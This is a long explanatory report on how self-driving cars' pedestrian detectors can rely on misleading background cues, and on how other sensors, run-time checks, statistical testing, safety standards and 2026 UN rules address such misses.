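The new planner's reliance on the car's own speed changed less than these gains suggest. When the researchers set the speed input to zero, the path error grew about ninefold in both planners, to 6.94 metres in VAD-tiny and 4.80 metres in the new one. The new planner had a lower collision rate in that test, 1.20% compared with 4.02% for VAD-tiny.

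The formula also needs examples of X in every context. If no recording includes a person on a motorway, the training data can't show how drivers respond to one there, so the adjustment has to rely on a guess.

### Will more data and larger models be enough?

Larger models trained on more pictures cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Li and colleagues compared versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on street scenes in weather and light absent from the driving data they were trained on. Using DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, to extract the features raised average precision from 33.5% to 50.6% in daytime fog and from 14.2% to 43.4% on rainy nights. These tests did not vary the location, but Janouskova and colleagues found a similar advantage when backgrounds changed. Accuracy was 15.6 points lower on rare backgrounds than on common ones for a small classifier, and 9.5 points lower for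 the larger SigLIP2.

More data should help. Sagawa and colleagues use a rule of thumb in which the gap between a group's loss on training pictures and its loss on new ones shrinks with the square root of the group's number of training pictures. A hundred times as much data would provide 5,600 pictures of waterbirds on land instead of 56 and cut the estimated gap for that group to a tenth.

But if the mix of scenes stayed the same, ordinary training would still reward the detector for using the background. A fleet operator can choose which pictures to keep, so the case for fleet data is strongest when the company selects rare scenes instead of simply collecting more driving.

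Making models larger has not stopped them from depending on surroundings so far. The recent detectors in the ContextShift tests missed far more objects after background swaps, and Qwen3-VL did poorly on the hardest Waterbirds combination. SigLIP2's 9.5-point drop on animals against rare backgrounds is weaker evidence, because cropping the images reduced it only to 7.9 points. Those animals may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, or the crops may still contain too much background.

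None of these tests used a model trained on a large company's fleet data, so they don't rule out that such data could solve the problem. A company could test this by measuring how often its detector misses obstacles in different places as the training set grows, and publishing the results.

### Who names the cue?

Worst-group training and last-layer retraining work best when someone already knows which cue is misleading. Even then, the number of groups grows quickly. The earlier test plan for a pedestrian detector had 144 combinations of conditions, so collecting 1,000 training examples of each would require 144,000 labelled pedestrians. The groups would still omit any cue that nobody had thought of.

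Some methods look for the difficult examples automatically. Jiang and colleagues describe Just Train Twice, which trains a model, finds the training examples with high loss, and trains again with those examples repeated. In Janouskova and colleagues' comparison on the artificial dog pictures, this method scored 90.2% and ordinary training scored 77.5%. But the examples with high loss can also include blurred pictures and wrong labels, and repeating those could do harm.

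Cropping can work without anyone naming a particular background, but only if the wrong cue is outside the object. It would not help a detector that recognises trucks by their white paint.

Training a model to resist attacks can make it depend more on backgrounds. Adversarial training adds small, deliberate changes to a model's training inputs so that it learns to withstand them. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 classifiers trained this way and found that they relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did. Their explanation is that an attacker can make only a limited total change, and must spread it more thinly if the model also uses the background. A team that protects its detector this way should therefore repeat its background tests afterwards.

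### From the laboratory to the road

None of these experiments tested a remedy on a deployed car. The tests closest to driving were Tang and colleagues', which used recordings and simulators, and Li and colleagues', which used street pictures.

A company could run its old and new detectors on the same live footage, with only the old one controlling the car. Suppose the old detector misses 10% of people on motorways and the new one misses 5%. In 400 encounters, the old one would miss about 40 people and the new one about 20. At the rates assumed earlier, a million customers' cars would have 400 encounters in a day, while 50 test cars would need about 11 years. Reviewers would have to find the people in the footage without relying on either detector, or they would overlook anyone both had missed.

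## Would other sensors or run-time checks catch what the camera misses?

A second sensor can catch much of what a camera-based detector misses. Lidar and radar measure distance directly, and the distance to a person is the same whether she stands on a pavement or a motorway. The car benefits only if its software uses the measurement correctly, which did not happen in Tempe. Most run-time checks are less useful because they look for signs of trouble, such as a dirty lens or an uncertain score. A confident miss shows no such signs, since the picture is sharp and the detector reports an empty road.

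### What each sensor measures

A camera can capture the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light, but it needs light, and objects have to stand out from their background.

A lidar measures distance by timing its laser pulses. A pulse that returns after 267 nanoseconds has travelled 80 metres, so it bounced off something 40 metres away. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, and the measured points become sparser with distance.

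Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog much better than light does. It measures speed from the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off something moving, but this captures only movement towards or away from the car. Someone walking straight across the road ahead can therefore appear stationary, like a signpost. Radar also locates objects only roughly. With an angular resolution of 1.5 degrees, it can't separate two objects less than about 1.6 metres apart when they are 60 metres away, so a pedestrian and the crash barrier beside her may be detected as one object.

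*An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) cites field tests at a junction in Colorado Springs. Radar detected vehicles 400 metres away but misclassified pedestrians and cyclists, who reflect little of its signal. Cameras and lidars did better with them at shorter range.

### Finding an obstacle without naming it

Suppose a lidar sits 1.8 metres above a flat road and sends out a pulse that should hit the road 60 metres ahead. The pulse comes back from 40 metres instead, so something is in the way. The height of the point it hit is

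height = sensor height × (1 − measured distance ÷ expected distance) = 1.8 × (1 − 40 ÷ 60) = 0.6 metres.

This calculation needs no classifier, so its result doesn't depend on the surroundings or on whether the obstacle is a sofa, a deer or a person.

Small objects are harder for lidar to detect. If the lidar's rows of pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, about 12 rows hit an adult 40 metres away, but only one hits a kitten 15 centimetres tall. At that distance, an error of 0.2 degrees in the estimated slope of the road would shift the road's expected height by 14 centimetres, nearly the height of the kitten.

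Software can use such measurements in two ways without classifying objects. A free-space system marks the road that the pulses show is clear and treats the rest as blocked or unknown. An occupancy system divides the space around the car into cells and estimates the chance that each contains something. Pulses that return from a cell raise the odds, and pulses that pass through it lower them. If the odds start at 1 to 100 and each return multiplies them by 10, three returns make them 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

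Either method can catch a confident miss by the camera, but exhaust fumes, spray and drifting plastic bags also return pulses. Suppose a car's detector misses one obstacle every 100,000 km, and a class-free system finds 90% of these obstacles but raises one false alarm every 1,000 km. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, the car should still brake for every alarm, but developers who want a smoother ride may be tempted to ignore the weaker ones.

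A car without lidar can use a neural network to predict from camera images which cells of the space around it are occupied. The network doesn't sort objects into classes, but it still learns from examples, so it could learn the same kind of shortcut, for example that the middle of a motorway lane is nearly always empty. Its predictions are therefore weaker protection against a confident miss than measured distances.

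### Darkness, fog and glare

*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, rates the sensors as follows.

| Sensor | Day | Night | Heavy rain, fog, snow or dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Excellent | Poor | Poor |
| Lidar | Very good | Very good | Poor |
| Radar | Good | Very good | Very good |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The survey rates cameras excellent for daytime operation, in which it includes sun glare, but elsewhere it lists glare among the conditions that degrade cameras.

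*RADE-Net* (2026) compares a radar-only detector with others in normal and bad weather. Detectors using lidar, alone or with a camera, did best in normal weather but much worse in fog, rain, sleet and snow. The radar-only detector beat them in nearly all the bad-weather categories, but it did poorly on pedestrians and bicycles, partly because the data set contained few of them. A pedestrian in thick fog may therefore be hard for all three sensors to detect.

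The radar-based detectors also scored notably better in bad weather than in normal weather. Snow is unlikely to improve a radar signal, so the bad-weather scenes were probably easier for another reason, such as having fewer vehicles. Comparing different detectors in the same weather is therefore more reliable than comparing one detector's scores across weather conditions.

In *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated drives, adding radar improved a camera-and-lidar detector at every fog density but did not make up for the effects of fog. The gain was smallest in dense fog, where the detector scored 0.66 with radar, compared with 0.78 in light fog. The simulated fog didn't degrade the radar, but the radar faced only forwards, so its field of view contained 43.4% of the objects in range.

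For ordinary driving, *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) reports that the top 67 detection methods on the nuScenes leaderboard all used lidar. The best camera-only method ranked 75th out of 338. Camera-only methods rank lower partly because it is hard to locate an object accurately in three dimensions from images, so the ranking doesn't show how many objects they failed to find.

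### The camera-only debate

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone. Waymo's sixth-generation cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*.

Tesla's main argument is that cameras already capture enough. In January 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI software, said that "the self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", quoted in New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's 'need AI, not sensors' claim* (2026). Humans also drive with their eyes, and Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts this as proof that driving by vision is possible.

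Dolgov replied, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), that cameras may be enough to roughly match a human driver, but that their safety stops improving too early for a car meant to be much safer. He showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera picked up almost nothing while the lidar registered a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, children chased dogs across an unlit street. Waymo, which sells the alternative, chose these examples, and they don't show how often a camera-only system would fail. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, makes a similar argument in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*, saying that rivals often reach "90% performance" quickly with cameras alone, but that this isn't enough to operate without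 a driver.

Tesla has acknowledged a difficulty of this kind. In October 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the main problem with running robotaxis at night was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). At the time, the Austin service closed at 11 p.m. By 12 November Tesla was announcing round-the-clock service in every city it served, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Later that month, Tesla claimed better detection of small animals in its release notes but gave no figure for it (Teslarati, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins*). The longer hours suggest that Tesla is more confident, but they don't show how well its cars detect these animals.

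Whether a picture contains "enough information" depends partly on distance. In an invented example, each camera pixel collects about 100 particles of light from the road and 105 from a kitten. The count varies randomly by about 10 per pixel, so one pixel provides almost no evidence. If the kitten covers 20 pixels at 40 metres, the total difference across them is 2.2 times the random variation, and about 1 in 80 equally large patches of empty road would look just as bright by chance. At about 18 metres in the same lighting, the kitten covers enough pixels for the difference to reach five times the variation, which is strong evidence. A car going 25 mph could still stop within that distance, but one going 35 mph would need about 22 metres. Better software could bring a detector closer to this limit but not past it, whereas driving more slowly or adding a sensor could compensate for the limit.

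Tesla's second argument is that sensors can disagree. Futurism quotes Musk as asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Teslarati reports his claim that this ambiguity adds risk and that Tesla's safety improved once it focused on cameras.

Disagreement between sensors does cause problems in practice. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two detectors that used lidar and radar, and tested them on cars. The camera helped in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or made the results worse. The researchers then trained a small network to estimate how reliable each part of the picture was, and weakened the unreliable parts before combining the data. This improved average precision by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone. So when poorly combined sensors lose their benefit, a better way of combining them can restore it without removing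 a sensor.

Some arithmetic also helps answer Musk's question, though only partly. Suppose two sensors each miss 1 encounter in 100 and each raise one false alarm every 1,000 km, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 1 encounter in 10,000 but has two false alarms every 1,000 km. If it brakes only when both agree, it has almost no false alarms but misses about 1 encounter in 50, which is worse than using one sensor. Tesla's emergency braking required the sensors to agree at the time of the Williston crash. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a miss does compared with needless braking.

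Cost is the third argument, and it is getting weaker. In the exchange Teslarati describes, the chief executive of Uber, which works with several makers of self-driving cars, said a solid-state lidar costs $500. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo car may soon cost about $60,000, and estimates that a camera-only car would save around $20,000. Neither figure comes from published accounts.

Crash records can't settle the debate, because the two fleets also differ in software, maps, speeds and roads. Waymo could run a cleaner test by training its perception system with and without lidar and radar data, then comparing what each version misses on the same recorded drives.

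### When two sensors miss together

The figure of 1 in 10,000 depends on the two sensors failing independently. A common-cause failure is a single cause that makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Suppose that a fifth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause. The shared cause then produces a double miss in 0.2 × 1%, or 0.2%, of encounters. Each sensor also misses 0.8% for reasons of its own, so the total is about

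0.002 + 0.008 × 0.008 = 0.002064,

or 1 encounter in about 480. That is roughly 20 times as many double misses as with independent sensors, and the shared cause accounts for 97% of them.

Adding a third sensor with the same miss rate and the same shared cause would improve this only to about 1 in 500. Keeping two sensors but halving the shared fraction would improve it to about 1 in 925. Popa mentions a New Jersey bill that would require two kinds of sensor in addition to cameras. Such a rule counts sensors but doesn't measure how much their failures overlap.

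Sensors can also fail together even if they share no parts, because some encounters are hard for both. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, and each sensor misses half of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Each sensor then misses about 1% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of encounter, both sensors miss together in about 1 encounter in 400. Testing only in easy conditions would give an estimate of 1 in 40,000.

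### What the sensors may share

Cameras and lidar can fail together for physical reasons, such as fog, or because of their software. If a company records very few people on motorways, the detectors trained on its camera and lidar data can both learn to predict an empty road. They may then miss the same person, even though lidar measures something quite different from a camera.

Training labels can carry errors from one sensor to another. *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels* (2025) describes using camera images to label radar points. The labels improved detection of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but they got worse as fog thickened. If the camera model overlooks people in unusual places, a radar model trained on its labels learns to treat those people's reflections as background.

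The sensors also usually feed the same tracker and planner. Many driver assistance systems discard radar reflections from stationary objects, because bridges and manhole covers produce so many. This can remove a stopped lorry that the radar detected but the camera missed. More sensors also can't correct a bad decision about a hazard the car has recognised. Waymo's cars have all three kinds of sensor, but the company paused its San Antonio service for five months after some cars became stuck on flooded roads, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*.

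Merging the sensor data in one network makes independence still harder to establish. Dolgov said that Waymo's sensors are "not backups to each other", because the system combines them into a single view. Combining them helps when the evidence is weak. In the earlier example, the blur on the fast road had odds of only 1 to 50 of being a person. If a few lidar points add independent evidence that favors a person by 20 to 1, the odds become 20 to 50, a probability of 29%. Two separate detectors with their own thresholds might each have discarded the person.

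A network that merges camera and lidar data can also learn to rely on context, and then the car has no separate lidar result to contradict it. A car can combine such a network with a simpler check that uses only the lidar distances. The check should be able to trigger the brakes directly, because a fault in a tracker shared with the network could disable both.

### Checks that look for doubt or damage

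Some detectors are designed to find unfamiliar objects. One approach flags parts of the image where no known class gets a high score, so it can't catch an obstacle that the network has confidently classified as road. Another approach measures how much the network's internal features differ from those in training. It may catch a sofa but miss a person on a motorway, because people and motorways are both familiar and only the combination is rare.

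Open-vocabulary detectors can search for any object, but one of them, Grounding DINO, missed 14% of the road obstacles in Mütze and colleagues' tests, even with the better prompt. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using vision-language models for situations far outside the company's usual training data, but says they are too slow for real-time control and not good enough at judging space on their own.

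False alarms are also a problem. Benchmarks for unfamiliar objects often report the share of ordinary pixels a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the pixels on unfamiliar objects. In a picture with 300,000 pixels of ordinary road, even a rate of 2% means 6,000 false alarms, 30 times the area of a distant pedestrian who covers 200 pixels. The software has to group the flagged pixels and ignore small groups, which may include the pedestrian.

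Monitors of degraded vision check the camera image for blur, glare, dirt or fog, so they miss confident errors in clear images. The reliability map from Park and colleagues could serve as such a monitor, but it would rate a clear view of a motorway as reliable even if the detector had missed a person standing there. A monitor that is too sensitive slows the car for every shower, but NHTSA's findings on Tesla show that warnings can also come too late or not at all.

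A driverless car has to clean its own cameras because it has no driver to notice a smeared lens. Tesla has fitted washers to the side cameras of some Austin robotaxis and is considering lasers that clear water from the glass, according to Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at a wild fix for Robotaxi's biggest weather problem* (2026). Cleaning restores information that dirt or water blocked, but a detector that relies on the wrong cues can still miss obstacles in a clear image.

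Waymo also runs a separate AI-based system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that risk a collision. It could block a path towards a pedestrian the car has detected, but to catch a missed pedestrian it would need to find obstacles independently. Waymo's description doesn't specify whether it can do this. If it uses the same object list as the planner, it won't block a path towards a pedestrian missing from that list.

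Comparing sensors is more promising. If lidar measures something half a metre tall in a lane that the camera detector reports as empty, the disagreement is a warning, even when the detector's confidence is high. Such a monitor still gives false alarms for spray and plastic bags, and small errors in aligning the two sensors cause some more. It also can't catch an object that both sensors miss.

### Slowing down and stopping

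Once a check raises an alarm, the car has to respond. Dolgov showed a Waymo car with a tree branch on some of its sensors. The wipers couldn't clear the branch, so the car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot. A car that relies on cameras alone has fewer ways to keep driving if something covers them.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. In the two fatal crashes that Popa describes, Teslas had stopped in traffic lanes and other vehicles hit them from behind. A false alarm on a motorway can therefore kill someone, so a fallback that stops the car also needs a safe place to do it. Slowing gradually does less harm when the alarm is false. With the braking and reaction times used earlier, slowing from 100 to 80 km/h shortens the stopping distance from about 63 metres to 42. If lidar first detects a small obstacle reliably at 50 metres, only the slower car can stop in time.

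A fallback that waits for an alarm doesn't help when the system confidently misses an obstacle, because nothing sets off the alarm. Slowing down whenever the car passes a stopped vehicle with its hazard lights on does help, even if the sensors detect nothing on the road around it. The car would then be using context to expect a person it hasn't detected. Nearly all of those slowdowns will turn out to be unnecessary, and each adds a few seconds to the trip and some risk from traffic behind.

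## How much testing is enough, and what do safety standards require?

Testing cannot prove that a car never misses a pedestrian, but it can put an upper limit on how often it does. Setting a useful limit takes a few thousand encounters for one kind of scene, and hundreds of millions of miles for deaths across all driving. The main safety standards require developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and let them choose most of the tests that support that argument.

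### What a run without misses shows

Suppose a perception system misses the pedestrian in a fraction p of encounters, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it misses nobody in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a run without misses would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no misses in 300 encounters can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 100. Claiming a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

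Those 3,000 encounters cover only one combination of conditions. The earlier test plan had 144 combinations, so showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 for each would take 432,000 encounters. Spreading 3,000 encounters over all 144 would leave about 21 for each, and 21 encounters without a miss only show that the rate is below roughly 1 in 7.

A single miss raises the requirement from 3,000 encounters to about 4,700. Even a very good system, with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 26% chance of missing someone in 3,000 encounters, so it would fail a zero-miss test in about 37 of the 144 combinations. A system that misses 1 person in 1,000 in every combination would pass in about 7 of them by luck, and a developer who published only those passes would make it look safer than it is.

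The encounters also have to be independent. Three thousand video frames of one woman count as one encounter, and 3,000 simulated women who differ only in coat colour provide little more evidence. The upper limit on the miss rate applies only to the conditions tested, so a simulator run with no misses supports a limit only for that simulator.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, made the same calculation for deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

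3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

Real fleets will have some deaths, and showing an improvement takes much longer than ruling out a bad record.

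| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes that the fleet really is 20% better and gives the test an 80% chance of detecting it.

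*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism matters most when judging a fleet after two or three deaths. It doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial distribution. It also matters little for the estimates in the billions of miles, because a fleet would have dozens of deaths over such distances, enough to make the normal approximation reasonable.

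Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before release still holds, although their fleet of 100 cars is out of date. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. At Kalra and Paddock's pace, that many cars would cover 275 million miles in about two months. But the cars belong to several companies with different software, so their miles can't simply be added together. And a company that collects the miles with paying passengers on board is gathering its evidence after release.

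### How many of those miles contain the person on the motorway?

If a car meets one person on a motorway every 100,000 km, as assumed earlier, a fleet would meet about 4,400 people in 275 million miles. If 1 in 100 of them is in the car's path, there would be 44 encounters in which a miss could kill. Even if none of these ended in a death, the fleet could still be missing up to about 7% of the people in its path, or 1 in 15.

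The company can learn more by counting misses instead of deaths. If reviewers checked all 4,400 encounters and found that the system had detected everyone, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 0.07%. But if they split the encounters by lighting, clothing and carried object, each combination would have about 120 on average, and the limit for each would rise to 2.4%.

When safety engineers discussed the RAND figures on a mailing list, Thomas (2016) objected in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the miles count only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those of the human drivers in the comparison. A robotaxi service can choose its streets and suspend its cars in storms, so its miles may not be comparable. A fleet that rarely uses motorways would also have far fewer encounters to review.

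Waymo reports 87 fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its human benchmark, a 93% reduction, which implies about 7 crashes where human drivers would have had about 94. Like the company's figure for serious crashes, this is weak evidence of how the cars perform in unusual scenes. If 2 of the 94 crashes would have involved someone in a highly unusual place, a fleet no better than human drivers in such places would still have had about a 14% chance of having no such crashes.

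### What happens to the evidence after an update?

A software update can make old test results obsolete. Retraining changes numbers throughout a neural network, so a network that gets better at detecting cyclists may get worse at detecting people beside broken-down cars. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and receives a new perception model every eight weeks. Each model would drive 8 million miles before being replaced, about 3% of the 275 million miles.

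Some earlier test results remain valid after a software update. If the update changes only the planner, the tests of the detector still apply, unless the new planner takes the car into different situations. Engineers can also run a new detector on recordings of every pedestrian the car encountered with the old one, which takes hours instead of years.

However, a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team tries 50 versions on the same 3,000 encounters and keeps the one that misses nobody, that version's perfect score is partly a result of how it was chosen. Abrecht and colleagues call this leakage, and note that it happens even when developers never see the test pictures, because they learn something about the contents from each score. The team therefore needs new encounters to test the final version, and another new set for the version after that.

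### Faults, weaknesses and trained components

Four documents cover most of what the industry means by a safety standard, and they deal with different parts of the problem.

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could keep control. A higher rating brings stricter rules for design and testing. The standard applies if a camera cable works loose or a memory error corrupts the list of detected objects. A detector that relies on pavements to recognise pedestrians has no such fault when it misses a person on the motorway, because its hardware and code are working as the engineers intended.

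ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that case. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the hazards of a system that works as designed but isn't good enough. Abrecht and colleagues set out its model of how such a system causes harm, which fits the motorway example well:

| Step in ISO 21448 | On the motorway |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The detector relies on pavements to recognise people |
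| Triggering condition | A person stands where there is no pavement |
| Output insufficiency | The detector reports nobody |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car doesn't brake |

The standard also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. If a detector misses people on motorways, that scenario is hazardous and unknown until the team sees it happen, so nobody has written a test for it. Once they have seen it, they can test a fix. Clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor the cars after release. Developers can look for unknown scenarios by driving in varied conditions and counting the surprises, but the rule of three applies here too, so a thousand hours without a surprise shows only that surprises come less often than about once in 333 hours.

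ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their data, training, testing and monitoring. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) In the motorway example, it would help most with the training data. A team that has to write down what the data should contain may notice that almost all the people in its data are standing on a pavement.

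UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600 lists many topics that the argument has to address and requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for detecting pedestrians, so the developer has to propose one and defend it.

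### A safety case for one claim

A full safety case has hundreds of claims. The invented branch below covers pedestrians away from crossings and uses the limits from the earlier test plan.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 100 km/h, the system is tracking a pedestrian away from a crossing by the time she is 75 metres away, in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters |
| Evidence from simulation | No failures in 3,000 encounters for each of the 72 combinations on open carriageway or motorway |
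| Evidence from the road | 1 failure among 400 people in newly recorded footage |
| Counter-evidence | The system first detects people at 96 metres on average in town, but at 81 metres on motorways |
| Field monitoring | Each month, reviewers check 1,000 new encounters that they found without using the detector |

The simulation results support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but the road results don't yet. One failure in 400 road encounters gives an upper limit of about 1.2%, which is 12 times what the claim allows. The true rate may still be below 1 in 1,000, since a system with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail at least once in 400 encounters about a third of the time.

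If people are equally visible in both places, detecting them 15 metres later on motorways suggests that the detector still depends somewhat on their surroundings. The later detection also leaves an average margin of only 6 metres.

The developer could claim a lower detection rate, such as 98 in 100 encounters, and have the car slow down near stopped vehicles. Or it could add a lidar check that can trigger the brakes. To show that lidar catches at least 95% of the people the camera misses, the developer would need about 60 such cases, with lidar catching the person in every one. If the camera misses 1 person in 400, finding 60 cases would take about 24,000 encounters. The million customers' cars in the earlier example would have that many encounters in 60 days, while fifty test cars would need more than 600 years.

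Before release, the developer should write a rule for when monitoring results would make it withdraw the claim. If the claim is true, a month with 1,000 encounters should produce one failure or fewer on average. Five or more would happen by chance less than once in 250 months, so that many would be a good reason to lower the speed limit or take the cars off motorways while engineers investigate.

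### Checking the argument against Bosch's list

Abrecht and colleagues list 14 safety concerns, which are reasons a neural network in a car's perception system might have a hidden weakness. They wrote the list to help engineers find problems, but people reviewing a safety case can also use it as a list of questions. Several of the concerns expose gaps in the branch above.

Labeling errors can hide failures in the road evidence. If an annotator and the detector both overlooked a dark figure beside a crash barrier, the test would record no failure. The people who are hardest to see are the most likely to be left out of the count this way, so the true number of misses in those 400 encounters could be higher than one.

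The simulation evidence is weaker because simulated scenes differ from real roads, a form of distribution shift called domain mismatch. All 216,000 simulated encounters share the same artificial light and textures, so one flaw in the simulator could affect every result. The reviewer should ask whether the developer has checked the simulator against real drives.

The entry on brittleness directly covers reliance on surroundings. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a detector labelled a monkey a person after researchers pasted a guitar over the monkey's picture. The branch varies the place but includes no test that changes only one thing at a time, so the developer can't tell which part of the motorway scene delays detection.

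Nobody can read a network's weights and confirm that it doesn't rely on pavements as a cue, so most of the evidence has to come from testing it as a black box. Two networks can also score the same in training but have different weaknesses. A safety case for one trained network therefore doesn't automatically transfer to its successor, even if engineers trained both with the same data and method.

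The list names problems but sets no thresholds, and Abrecht and colleagues deliberately leave the remedies to each project. A developer could therefore write a paragraph under each of the 14 headings and still have a detector that relies on pavements as a cue.

### The law in late 2026

In the United States, no federal agency approves an automated driving system before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, most of which predate driverless cars. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 of those standards apply to new designs, particularly automated ones. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Crash reports and recalls, such as the one for Waymo's school-bus software, mostly come after something has gone wrong on the road.

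After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) recommended checks before testing on public roads. It asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety self-assessments, and to judge whether their safeguards, including operator monitoring, were adequate. It also asked Arizona to require companies to apply for permission to test, and to have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit. Reviewers could have questioned Uber's one-second braking delay and its use of a single operator. They would have found a learned shortcut only if they had asked for a test that could reveal it.

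The largest recent change came on 24 June 2026, when the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The forum voted on identical requirements under two treaties, as The Korea Herald explains. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. Under that agreement, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country decides how much of the text to put into its own law and must explain in writing if it can't adopt it.

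An official of the UN working party expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) put the date about a month after its publication in July. If the January date is right, no manufacturer will have an approval under the new UN regulation before the end of 2026.

The UN rules require manufacturers to make a safety case showing that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but don't make them follow fixed test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and monitoring after release. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the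 drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on these requirements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

Manufacturers still partly decide how careful a "competent and careful" driver is. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they explain how they apply the comparison, and no single approach is presumed to be better. A developer could compare its car with an average driver's crash rate over all roads, or with an alert driver who sees hazard lights and slows down. A system that misses people in unusual places, such as on a motorway, might pass the first comparison easily and fail the second.

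A separate UN rule, number 171, covers driver assistance and is in force in the European Union (*UN Regulation No 171*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). The EU has also had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up an authorisation scheme whose safety benchmark, "careful and competent human drivers", is much like the UN's. As of 2025, the government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

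Published summaries of the UN rules don't mention a test for spurious cues, and the rules are unlikely to contain one because they don't set fixed test procedures. American crash reporting and recalls don't require one either. An authority reviewing a safety case could still ask for background swaps if its reviewers know to do so. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a proposed amendment would make manufacturers document what each simulation tool covers and where its limits lie. That documentation would help them answer such a request.

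### Should regulators set the test themselves?

Officials and industry bodies have mostly welcomed the flexible approach. AAMVA (2026), which represents the American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safety research on automated vehicles at Warwick, said common rules would prevent the fragmented approaches that have made extra work for developers (University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026)). But China told the UN working party that its national regulation would add more detailed provisions to the global text.

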